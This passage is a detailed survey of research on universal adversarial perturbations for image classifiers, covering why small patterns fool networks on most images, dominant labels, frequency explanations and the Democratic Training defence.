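Cui and colleagues extended the gradient approach to build universal perturbations. They started with the leading eigenvector of the gradients' second-moment matrix, choosing the sign that fooled more images. They then recomputed the gradients at the perturbed images that still had their original label, added another step to the perturbation, and repeated the process. Choi and Farnia later used the leading eigenvector in the same way for universal directions.

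With an ℓ2 budget of 10, the resulting perturbation fooled VGG-19 on 74.9% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 59.9% for the 2016 algorithm and 17.0% for random noise. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding rates were 83.5%, 77.4% and 52.0%. The comparison capped the 2016 algorithm at ten passes, which may have lowered its rates. Even so, repeated first-order steps find strong universal perturbations without explicitly measuring curvature.

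### Must accuracy and vulnerability go together?

Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy. One NeurIPS reviewer asked how this fits with defences that report almost no loss of accuracy, and another wrote that the paper does not explain what causes the conflict or whether it can be solved. Jetley and colleagues' experiments all remove directions from images after training, but a network trained without those directions could learn to use others.

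In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the training data change. They measured the margin, the length of the shortest perturbation within a chosen subspace that changes the predicted label. In an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions, one direction carried the label and the rest were noise. The trained network's median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. They argue that networks create boundaries only along directions in which they find discriminative features, which help to tell the classes apart.

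For real images, they measured margins at different spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. To check whether the architecture caused this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained the networks. The margins largely swapped too, so the data had determined where the boundaries formed.

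Their CIFAR-10 experiment bears most directly on the claim that accuracy and vulnerability are inseparable. A network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had boundaries at all frequencies, and its accuracy fell to 27.45% when the group removed the high frequencies from the test images. By the logic of the projection tests, the network needed those frequencies. But a network trained only on images without them lost just about 3 points of accuracy on ordinary test images, and its margins at high frequencies became large. A trained network can therefore depend on a direction that is barely needed for the task.

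This shows that the close link between accuracy and vulnerability in a finished network does not fully carry over to a retrained one. The second network is still not robust, because it has nearby decision boundaries at low frequencies.

The group also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 after replacing 100 of its training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct labels. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images along the original attack directions, but changed far less around other images. If the score were additive in every direction, weakening the response to a pattern near one image would weaken it everywhere. The attack directions may differ too much between images for this to be a fair test of additivity, but networks can evidently adjust their response locally.

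In practice, robustness still reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Across four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget, the robust networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on clean images. Only two beat their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points, and one of those counterparts had a different architecture. But the loss has shrunk. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

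These figures don't establish whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a two-class problem in which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust, and reports Nakkiran's suggestion that the family of classifiers is too simple. Jetley and colleagues allow for this possibility, since they expect that a robust network would have to use features in a more sophisticated way than current networks do. Their claim therefore applies to existing networks and not necessarily to all possible ones.

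### Vulnerable directions that carry no information

Melamed and colleagues prove that a direction can be vulnerable even though the network gains nothing from it. They study a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0)

The sign of N(x) is the label. All the data lie exactly in a subspace P, and training changes only the weights wᵢ. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to wᵢ, and those inputs all lie in P. So the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P, written ŵᵢ, keeps its random starting value for ever. Now consider the direction

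z = Σ ŵᵢ (over units with uᵢ < 0) − Σ ŵᵢ (over units with uᵢ > 0)

Moving along z increases the inputs to the units that lower the score and decreases the inputs to those that raise it. If there are many more unused dimensions than hidden units, a short step along z turns a positive label negative, and a short step along −z does the opposite. Only the sign and length of the step vary between inputs, so z is a universal direction but not a universal perturbation.

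Every data point has a component of zero along z, so projecting inputs onto P would remove the vulnerability without changing any prediction on clean inputs. Smaller starting weights also reduce the vulnerability, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. In an experiment with a three-layer network and MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components, smaller starting weights made attacks outside the data subspace harder and hardly affected attacks within it.

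The theorem is hard to reconcile with the frequency experiment. Images without high frequencies also lie in a subspace, so leftover random weights should have made the CIFAR-10 network vulnerable at high frequencies, but its margins there were large. The architectures may explain the difference. A convolutional filter covers only a few pixels and responds to a broad range of frequencies, so training on low frequencies also changes its response to high ones. In the theorem's fully connected network, training never changes the unused part of the weights. Regularisation could also explain the large margins if the CIFAR-10 training included it.

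## Does the perturbation carry features that outweigh the image?

Jetley and colleagues treat a universal perturbation as extra evidence for a class, which the network adds to the evidence in the image. In their 2020 paper on the mutual influence of images and perturbations, Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the perturbation's features dominate those of the image, so the network responds to the perturbation and the image acts as noise. Their evidence comes from the logits and does not depend on the shape of the decision boundary.

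### Comparing three sets of logits

The method runs the network three times, on the image alone, on the perturbation alone and on the two added together. Each run gives a vector of logits, with 1,000 entries for an ImageNet classifier. Zhang and colleagues then compute the Pearson correlation between the logits p of one part and the logits q of the combined input:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²)

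Here p̄ and q̄ are the means of the two vectors. If the perturbation's logits correlate strongly with those of the combined input, the network scores the classes much as it would for the perturbation alone. An invented example with five classes shows the calculation.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Perturbation alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
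| Both together | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

For the image, the correlation is −16/√(50 × 66.8) ≈ −16/57.8 ≈ −0.28. For the perturbation, it is 58.6/59.6 ≈ 0.98.

If the network were linear and had no constant terms, the third row would be the sum of the first two, and the combined logits would be (8, 3, 3, 9, 0). Class 4 would still win, but the correlations would be 0.50 with the image and 0.55 with the perturbation. The network in the example therefore suppressed most of what the image contributed.

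To check that the correlation is meaningful, Zhang and colleagues added the two photographs in each of 1,000 random ImageNet pairs and classified the results with VGG19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the combined picture the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 and the lower 0.27.

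In the other 555 pairs, the network chose a label that belonged to neither photograph. One photograph still had a higher correlation than the other, 0.63 against 0.33 on average. So a gap between the correlations is not enough to show that the stronger input decided the label.

### Noise, universal perturbations and per-image perturbations

Zhang and colleagues next added different kinds of perturbation to a single photograph, again using VGG19. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, changed the logits little. The noisy photograph's logits had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean photograph and a low correlation with those of the noise alone. The Euclidean norm of this noise is about two and a half times the largest that the usual budget of ℓ∞ = 10 permits.

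With a universal perturbation targeting "sea lion", the logits for the perturbed photograph resembled those for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the original photograph's logits was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the photograph, though by a smaller margin. With a per-image perturbation targeting "sea lion", the resulting logits resembled the photograph's more than the perturbation's, even though the attack succeeded.

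The near-zero correlation with the photograph is less striking than it looks. A successful targeted perturbation sends most images to one class. If the perturbed images' logits then vary little from image to image, they cannot also follow the clean images' logits, which differ. If two vectors of n logits are each flat except for one peak, and the peaks are in different places, their correlation is −1/(n − 1). For five classes that is −0.25, so the −0.28 in the example is close to what any successful attack would produce. For 1,000 classes it is nearly zero. A perturbation that worked through shared boundary normals or curved boundaries would give the same figure if it moved every image deep into the "sea lion" region.

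Success doesn't guarantee a low correlation, because a perturbation could raise the "sea lion" logit and leave the other 999 unchanged. The per-image attack came closer to this. But a universal perturbation has to overcome a different leading class in each photograph, so it usually needs to change the logits much more.

The logits for the perturbation alone are more informative. The perturbation is an almost blank image, in which values within a colour channel differ by at most 20 out of 255. Removing the photograph changes the input far more than adding the perturbation did, yet the logits stay much the same. Theories about the decision boundaries near photographs do not predict this result for an input so far from them.

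The additive scores of Jetley and colleagues predict part of this result. If a pattern adds a fixed amount of evidence for "sea lion", it should do so on a blank background too. But if the scores add, the photograph's contribution should also remain in the combined logits, as it does in the linear version of the example. The correlation could fail to show that contribution either because the network suppresses it or because the perturbation's logits are much larger. Correlation doesn't measure the size of the logits, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

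### Making a perturbation without the training images

If photographs are only background noise, an attacker should be able to use almost any photographs as the base set. Zhang and colleagues tested this with targeted universal perturbations at ℓ∞ = 10. For a target class t, they minimised the average over the base set of

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x + v) − zₜ(x + v), −κ)

The limit κ, like the cap in Shafahi and colleagues' loss, keeps a few images from dominating the average. The optimiser used only the gradient of zₜ, so it raised the target's logit instead of lowering the logits of competing classes.

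The base set came from ImageNet's training images, from one of the object-detection datasets COCO and VOC, or from the scene dataset Places365. The table gives the targeted success rates on ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes.

| Base set | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
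| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The choice of target matters more than the choice of photographs, which makes little difference. Standard deviations across the eight classes range from 5 to 17 percentage points.

This result is useful to an attacker, but it gives the noise interpretation only limited support. COCO and VOC contain many of the same kinds of object as ImageNet, such as dogs and cars. Zhang and colleagues also tried white images and Gaussian noise as the base set, and both worked less well than photographs. Evidently, a perturbation has to be optimized to overcome the structure of natural images, which random noise lacks. The COCO and VOC result also fits the geometric explanations, since any directions that the decision boundaries share near ImageNet photographs would probably recur near other photographs.

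Zhang and colleagues point out shapes like sea lions in the perturbations that target the "sea lion" class, but these patterns mostly do not make other networks predict that class. The pattern computed on VGG19 made VGG16 classify 44.5% of images as "sea lion", and the pattern computed on VGG16 did the same to 13.7% of images on VGG19. Between networks of different families, the rate never exceeded 1.7% and was mostly below 0.1%, the share of sea lions in the test set. The same patterns still changed the labels of 35% to 60% of images on those networks. So the "sea lion" feature is largely specific to one network or closely related ones, and something else must account for most of the transfer. Xu and colleagues' "hen" pattern did make other networks predict "hen", but it used more than three times the perturbation budget.

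### Why do untargeted perturbations have dominant labels?

If an untargeted perturbation has a dominant feature of its own, that would explain why so many images get the same label even though the attacker didn't choose one. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) investigated this on VGG16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. Their perturbation had a fooling rate of 97.4%, and the network classified 90.1% of all images as "brain coral".

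They first tested the 2016 hypothesis that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. If "brain coral" filled most of the space, random noise should often lead there too. But when they added enough noise to fool the network on 42.7% of images, only 50 of 50,000 were classified as "brain coral", the normal share for that class. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the share of images reaching a class is proportional to its volume. The 2016 group didn't claim that the two were proportional, and noise moves a photograph in random directions, not specifically in the few where the region might be large.

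In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues computed each perturbation from images of a single class. Pictures of carbonara again led to "brain coral", but quilts led to "candle", accordions to "peacock" and tow trucks to "dome". Repeated runs with the same class usually gave the same dominant label. These results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that a label dominates because its region is large, since the choice of training class should then not change the label.

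The perturbation computed only from images of quilts fooled VGG16 on 91.8% of all images and ResNet-152 on 77.6%, compared with 97.4% and 90.2% for one computed from images of every class. Optimising on a single class can therefore produce a pattern that fools a network on most images, although the images used affect which pattern results.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the logits for the perturbation alone with the average logits for all perturbed images. The two rankings of classes were almost identical. They conclude that the perturbation overshadows the photographs, but averaging makes this conclusion less secure. In a linear network without constant terms,

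average of z(x + v) = z(v) + average of z(x)

The averaging cancels most of what is particular to each photograph, so the perturbation would stand out even if the network had suppressed nothing.

Comparing responses inside the network avoids this problem because it treats each image separately. For 100 images, Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a layer's response to the perturbed image and its responses to the image alone and the perturbation alone. The response to the perturbed image was more similar to the image's in the first few layers, but more similar to the perturbation's in most later ones. As the perturbation was optimised, the similarity between its logits and those of the perturbed image rose along with the fooling rate.

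Some images consistently keep their labels under different perturbations. Five separately computed perturbations each left between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 test images with their labels unchanged, and any two shared more than 1,000 of these images. If each perturbation failed on a random set of images, the overlap would be about 35. The images that kept their labels tended to have repetitive patterns or strong edges, so an image's content still affects whether a perturbation changes its label.

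Dominant labels also occur in classifiers of spoken commands. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) proposed explanations based on both the geometry of the decision boundaries and features of the data.

### Patterns optimised to take over

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, turned the claim into an objective. They looked for a small pattern v for which the network's output barely depends on the image:

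f(x + v) ≈ f(v) for every image x

Here f is the vector of logits, and the method maximises the cosine similarity between the two sides over many photographs, with no term that rewards a wrong label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the resulting pattern fooled VGG19 on 97.5% of images. The network classified 92.9% of the perturbed images as "common iguana", the class it also gave the pattern alone. Using Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity reduced the share classified as the pattern's class to 30.4%.

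Ye and colleagues' pattern had a fooling rate of 94.2% on a ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues used the same objective in their 2021 paper but reached only 80.2% on that network. Ye and colleagues ran about twelve times as many optimisation steps, which may explain the difference.

They also tracked activity through the layers of VGG19 for 10,000 images. In deeper layers, the activity caused by the combined input became steadily less like the photograph's and more like the pattern's. By the last convolutional layer, before the fully connected layers that choose a class, it mostly resembled the pattern's.

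To test this further, Ye and colleagues kept VGG19's convolutional layers, replaced its 1,000 classes with the ten of CIFAR-10 and trained only the fully connected layers on the new task, reaching 87.0% accuracy. When they added the old ImageNet pattern without adapting it, the network classified 99.99% of the images as "frog". The "iguana" output no longer existed, so the pattern could not have relied on it and must have produced nearly the same convolutional features for every image. This is the most direct evidence that a small perturbation can almost completely override a photograph's own features.

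However, Ye and colleagues also show that a universal perturbation can fool a network on most images without making it assign them all to one class. On VGG19, the 2016 perturbation sent only 15.7% of images to its most common class, although its reported fooling rate was 77.8%. A perturbation from a generator network called GAP sent 8.1% to its top class, with a fooling rate of 80.1%. For NAG, another generator, the figures were 1.6% and 83.8%. NAG produces many different perturbations, so its low share might come from pooling several with different dominant classes, but this cannot explain the 2016 figure, which comes from a single perturbation.

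### Neural collapse

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, propose a reason why such different photographs should respond alike. Late in training, a network's features for images of the same class tend to converge on the average for that class, a phenomenon that researchers call neural collapse. The features here are the activity h(x) just before the final linear layer. If μ_c is the average feature vector for class c, then

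Σ_W = average of (h(x) − μ_c)(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ → 0

where the average runs over all images and classes. Ye and colleagues argue that this loss of variety is the essential reason why universal perturbations exist.

Neural collapse doesn't explain why one perturbation works across classes. It gives images of the same class similar features, but it keeps the average features of different classes apart. Even when two images have the same features, the same perturbation may change those features differently, because h can have different derivatives at the two images. At most, neural collapse explains why a perturbation that fools the network on one image of a dog breed also fools it on other images of that breed.

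The attack that Ye and colleagues built on this idea is nevertheless very effective. It minimises the cosine similarity between h(x) and h(x + v) to move the features away from their original direction, without specifying a target direction. The table gives its results on ImageNet validation images at ℓ∞ = 10, including those for three DeiT vision transformers.

| Network | Fooling rate | Share of images in the most common class |
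|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% |
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% |
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% |

On all nine networks, the most common class was the one the network gave the perturbation alone, which extends the central finding well beyond one VGG network and one photograph. But AlexNet has one of the highest fooling rates and by far the lowest share in a single class, so the strength of an attack does not depend on how much one label dominates.

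Ye and colleagues report that the features collapse even further after the attack, with less variation within classes relative to the variation between them. For the perturbed images, however, they grouped the features by predicted label. Images with the same predicted label are likely to have similar features, so some of the extra collapse comes from the grouping.

They also found that reducing the base set from 50,000 images to 1,000, one per class, lowered the fooling rates by less than one percentage point. This fits neural collapse, since one image would then represent its whole class. But the perturbations from quilts also fooled images of classes with no images in the base set, which similarity within a class cannot explain.

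The attack does suggest why "brain coral" so often dominates on VGG16. When Ye and colleagues added a term for a chosen target, the targeted success rate was 93.7% for "brain coral" and 73% to 84% for ten randomly chosen classes. Optimising for any wrong label would tend to lead to a class that is easier to reach. The advantage is not large, which may be why other base sets and objectives lead to other labels. The dominant pattern for VGG16 was a "sock" when the base set came from ImageNet and a "church" when it came from COCO.

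### A fall in entropy, and a defence

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for dominance in how activity spreads across a layer. They convert the activities of a layer's units into positive shares pₖ that add up to 1, using the same function that turns logits into probabilities. The layer's entropy is then

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

It is high when many units have similar shares and low when a few units hold most of the total.

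On a ResNet-50, targeted universal perturbations hardly changed the entropy of early layers but clearly reduced that of deep ones. The perturbation alone had low entropy in the deep layers, and adding it to images moved their entropy towards that value. In one set of tests, entropy fell from 7.1 for clean images to 5.62 for perturbed ones. Assuming natural logarithms, this is equivalent to a drop from about 1,200 equally active units to about 280. Sun and colleagues infer that a small number of features dominate the prediction, though "small" is a loose description of several hundred units.

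Their defence, Democratic Training, fine-tunes a finished network on at most 5% of the original training data:

1. Take a clean image and change it slightly, within a perturbation budget, so as to lower the entropy of a deep layer.
2. Keep the correct label for the changed image.
3. Train the network on both versions, minimising αL(changed) + (1 − α)L(clean), where α sets the balance between them.

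The defender does not need to compute universal perturbations or know the attacker's target. On seven networks, the average targeted success rate of existing perturbations fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, gave similar protection but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

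New attacks on the repaired networks were more successful. Perturbations computed afresh on six of them succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% before the repair, and 40.9% of the time on one network. Untargeted perturbations computed before the repair still fooled the repaired networks on 30.0% of images, down from 90.7%.

The success of the defence does not show that low entropy causes the vulnerability. Sun and colleagues also designed an attack that penalises any fall in entropy. On the original ResNet-50, it kept the entropy at 7.07, almost the clean value, and still had a targeted success rate of 75.9%, compared with 76.4% without the penalty. So the fall in entropy is a common side effect that an attacker can avoid with almost no drop in the success rate.

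Democratic Training also reduced this attack's success rate to below 0.1%. The fine-tuning must therefore weaken something that the perturbations use whether or not they lower the entropy. For untargeted perturbations on VGG19, Sun and colleagues saw no clear difference in entropy between clean and perturbed images, which is another reason not to rely on entropy as a sign of an attack.

### Does "dominant feature" explain anything?

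If f(x + v) ≈ f(v), universality follows immediately. The right-hand side does not contain x, so if v alone gets a certain label, v added to almost any photograph gets that label too. But this is close to restating the phenomenon in a stronger form, because it doesn't explain why the photograph has so little effect on the network's output.

The restatement is still useful because it yields testable predictions. The network's label for the perturbation alone should match its most common label for perturbed images, and it did on all nine networks in the FG-UAP tests. Photographs from other collections should work as a base set, and they do. A perturbation that controls the convolutional features should still work when the classes change, as it did on CIFAR-10.

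The evidence for the original claim about whole logit vectors is much thinner. The correlations discussed in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper come from one photograph, one network and one target class, with further cases in a supplement. The 2021 paper covers many more images but averages their logits. A better test would report the correlation image by image for many targets, and the size of each logit vector. That would show how often the network suppresses the photograph and how often the perturbation merely adds a larger score.

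Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) titled a short version of the work *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, after the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, who require a feature to help predict the true label. Universal perturbations may not meet that definition. A pattern that reliably makes a network answer "sea lion" may contain no information about real sea lions, and the poor transfer of targeted perturbations suggests that much of the pattern contains none. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that universal perturbations contain significantly less signal that generalises to new images than per-image perturbations do. This fits poorly with an account in which universal perturbations are features in their own right and per-image ones resemble noise.

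The two findings are compatible if they concern different properties. A pattern can control the output on its own without being a good guide to the true class, and a per-image perturbation can contain useful information about a class but have little effect when separated from its image. The dominance of a universal perturbation would then depend on how strongly the network responds to it, and the logits do not show why that response is stronger than the response to a photograph with more than ten times its norm.

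## Why can a faint pattern outweigh a visible image?

A photograph's norm comes mostly from broad areas of light and dark, while a universal perturbation consists largely of fine detail. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* that the two therefore interfere little with each other. In their account, networks respond strongly to fine detail, and a faint pattern can contain more of it than the photograph does.

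### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. Clear sky has low frequencies, while fur and woven cloth have high ones. The Fourier transform splits each colour channel of an N × N image into waves:

X(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

The size of X(u, v) gives the strength of the wave that completes u cycles in one direction and v in the other, and its phase gives the wave's position. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest wave has 112 cycles and alternates from one pixel to the next. The squared strengths add up to the image's squared ℓ2 norm, apart from a constant factor, so each frequency accounts for part of it.

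In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues averaged the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and found most of the strength at low frequencies. This could let a faint perturbation outweigh an image at high frequencies. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that high frequencies make up 0.5% of the squared norm of an ImageNet photograph whose norm is 50,000. The high-frequency part then has a norm of 50,000 × √0.005 ≈ 3,500. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 10 has a norm of 3,900. If nearly all of it is at high frequencies, it is stronger there than the photograph, although the photograph's total norm is 13 times as large.

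### Does fine detail decide the label?

To separate the effect of frequency from that of strength, Zhang and colleagues took the content of one frequency range from an image, scaled it to a chosen magnitude and added it to another photograph. They compared the network's outputs as in their earlier work on logits. Stronger content had more influence on the output, but frequency mattered more than strength, and higher frequencies had more influence than lower ones.

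They also made hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People mostly see the first photograph. The table gives VGG19's accuracy on ImageNet when each part appears alone and when the two appear together. The cutoff between low and high frequencies is measured in cycles across the image.

| Cutoff (cycles) | High part alone | Low part alone | Hybrid, label of high part | Hybrid, label of low part |
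|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23.1% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 31.1% | 10.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 41.8% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 53.3% | 3.0% | 34.3% | 0.2% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because the two parts are almost equally useful alone. When they are combined, the high part loses about a third of its accuracy and the low part loses about 95%. This is good evidence that fine detail can override coarse content even when the coarse content has a much larger norm.

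If fine detail in the photograph competes with the perturbation, photographs with more of it should be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues measured this detail by the entropy of an image's Fourier spectrum:

E = −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v)

Here P(u, v) is the probability assigned to each entry in the spectrum. In most photographs, energy is concentrated at low frequencies, so a wider spread usually means more fine detail. But entropy doesn't depend on which frequencies hold the energy. For example, a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide has almost no spread, even though its frequency is the highest possible.

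The prediction held on VGG19. A universal perturbation targeting "red panda" succeeded on about 40% of images in the most resistant classes and 100% in the least resistant ones. The most resistant classes had repetitive detail, like a peacock's feathers, while the least resistant included plain white washbasins. In one middle layer, the responses to the clean and perturbed versions of an image had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for high-entropy images and about 0 for low-entropy ones.

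The group also ranked all 1,000 classes by entropy and by attack success, and reported a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the rankings. That figure is meaningful only if they subtracted the average rank first, because two unrelated rankings of 1,000 classes would otherwise have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

### Hiding one image inside another

Deep steganography hides a secret image inside a cover image. One neural network encodes the secret image as a faint perturbation, which is added to the cover, and another recovers the secret image from the result. In the universal version, the same perturbation works with any cover, so the cover is only a disturbance. The group had described the photograph in a universal attack the same way.

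The encoder in Zhang and colleagues' experiment changed cover pixels by an average of 2.4 out of 255. The decoder recovered the secret image with an average error of 3.5, or 2.0 when it received the perturbation without a cover. The perturbations had very high frequencies. To find out why, the group replaced the encoder with a rule that divided the secret image by ten, which leaves its frequencies unchanged, and trained only the decoder. The decoder recovered the secret image reasonably well without a cover but failed with one, evidently because a faint copy of one photograph is too hard to separate from another photograph.

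The effect of changing the cover was consistent with competition between frequencies. For natural secret images, the average error was 1.9 with flat covers, 3.5 with natural covers and 98 with random noise.

The comparison with steganography shows that high frequencies are a good place for a signal that must survive being added to an unknown photograph. But a steganographic encoder and decoder learn to work together, and nobody trains a classifier to read universal perturbations, so the comparison cannot explain why classifiers are so sensitive to them.

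### High-pass perturbations

Zhang and colleagues next optimised universal perturbations through a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies. These perturbations are less visible to people, and their fooling rates at ℓ∞ = 10 are only moderately lower.

| Network | Ordinary | High-pass |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| VGG16 | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| VGG19 | 94.4% | 90.1% |
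| ResNet-152 | 86.7% | 78.4% |

Universal perturbations therefore hardly need the lowest frequencies. For VGG19, the filter removed waves with fewer than 30 cycles in both directions, about 7% of all frequencies. The middle and high frequencies all remained, so the experiment doesn't show that the finest detail is responsible for fooling the network.

### Stripes, checkerboards and procedural noise

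Some repeated patterns fool networks without being optimised. In their work on data-free attacks, Zhang and colleagues added simple patterns to photographs, changing each pixel value by up to about 25 out of 255, two and a half times the usual limit. The average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks was 67.3% with uniform noise, 35.9% with horizontal stripes, 32.3% with vertical stripes and 25.3% with a checkerboard. The checkerboard reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 3.1%, but SENet's was still 50.5%.

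Removing high frequencies from the photographs as well, within the same total budget, lowered the average accuracy under the checkerboard to 20.8%. This could be because the photograph competes less with the checkerboard, or because the networks lose information they need to classify the photograph.

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González made perturbations with formulas that computer artists use to generate textures. Perlin noise blends random gradients on a grid, here into marbled bands, and Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch. The researchers generated 1,000 patterns of each type with an ℓ∞ budget of 16. Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of clean images, 27.0% with a typical random noise pattern, 49.1% with a typical Gabor pattern and 57.7% with a typical Perlin pattern. The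 most effective Perlin pattern raised the error rate to 73.2% on Inception v3 and 86.7% on VGG-19.

A theory of why repeated patterns work comes from Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. If the image wraps around at its edges, a wave e that enters a convolutional filter h comes out as the same wave, multiplied by a number that depends only on its frequency:

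h ∗ e = ĥ(u, v) · e

Here ∗ means applying the filter across the image, and ĥ is the filter's Fourier transform. When several such layers follow one another without non-linear steps between them, these numbers are multiplied together. The input that most disturbs the last layer is then a single wave with some mixture of colours, and it is the same wave for every photograph.

Real networks have non-linear steps, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction. They chose one wave for four ImageNet networks and added it to the images, limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 10. It fooled the networks on 34.6% to 49.7% of images, compared with 8.2% to 11.5% for random noise. A single wave is much weaker than an optimised perturbation, but the same wave still works across many images.

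The theory may also explain why the striped "frog" pattern of Jetley and colleagues worked whether it was added or subtracted. Reversing the sign of a wave is the same as shifting it by half a cycle, and a convolutional network tends to respond similarly to shifted patterns.

### Are universal perturbations strictly high-frequency?

Zhang and colleagues claim that perturbations that fool a model on most images are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. Their evidence is that fooling rates fell when they penalised roughness during optimisation or removed the perturbation's high frequencies with a low-pass filter.

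Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, tested narrower frequency ranges. They divided images into 8 × 8-pixel blocks and each block into 64 frequencies, of which they called 10 low, 44 middle and 10 high. On ResNet-50, a perturbation with only middle frequencies had a fooling rate of 84.9%, compared with 84.2% for the 2016 algorithm. Low or high frequencies alone did much worse, while middle and high frequencies together reached 91.7%.

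Deng and Karam set a separate limit for each frequency, based on what people notice, so the three ranges had unequal limits overall. Using every limit in full would give a root-mean-square pixel change of about 7 for the low range, 14 for the middle and 18 for the high, while an ℓ∞ limit of 10 allows at most 10. The middle range therefore had an advantage over the 2016 algorithm, and it also contained far more frequencies than the other two ranges. But the high range did badly despite having the loosest limit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that higher frequencies are always more effective.

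These results are compatible with the high-pass experiment, since the filter used on VGG19 would pass nearly all of Deng and Karam's middle range. The disagreement is partly about which frequencies count as high.

Tsuzuku and Sato's results contradict the claim more directly. Their ImageNet networks were sensitive to waves of low and middle frequency and fairly robust to high ones, and the universal perturbations of 2016 had similar spectra. Yin and colleagues also added fixed waves to ImageNet photographs, with random signs and at most 31 cycles in either direction. Some of these reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to below 30%. Almost all the waves they tested were in the range that the high-pass filter removed. This shows that a low-frequency pattern can fool a network on many images, but not that low frequencies are as efficient as high ones, because the waves' peaks were generally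 at least 15 out of 255, above the usual limit on perturbation size.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, under a tight budget, the most effective universal perturbations use more than the lowest frequencies, so "strictly" is too strong.

Zhang and colleagues contrast universal perturbations with per-image ones. Yin and colleagues had found that per-image perturbations are not strictly high-frequency; for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they were spread evenly across the spectrum. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequencies of per-image perturbations depend on the dataset, with higher frequencies for CIFAR-10 and low to middle ones for ImageNet. The two kinds of perturbation may therefore differ little on ImageNet.

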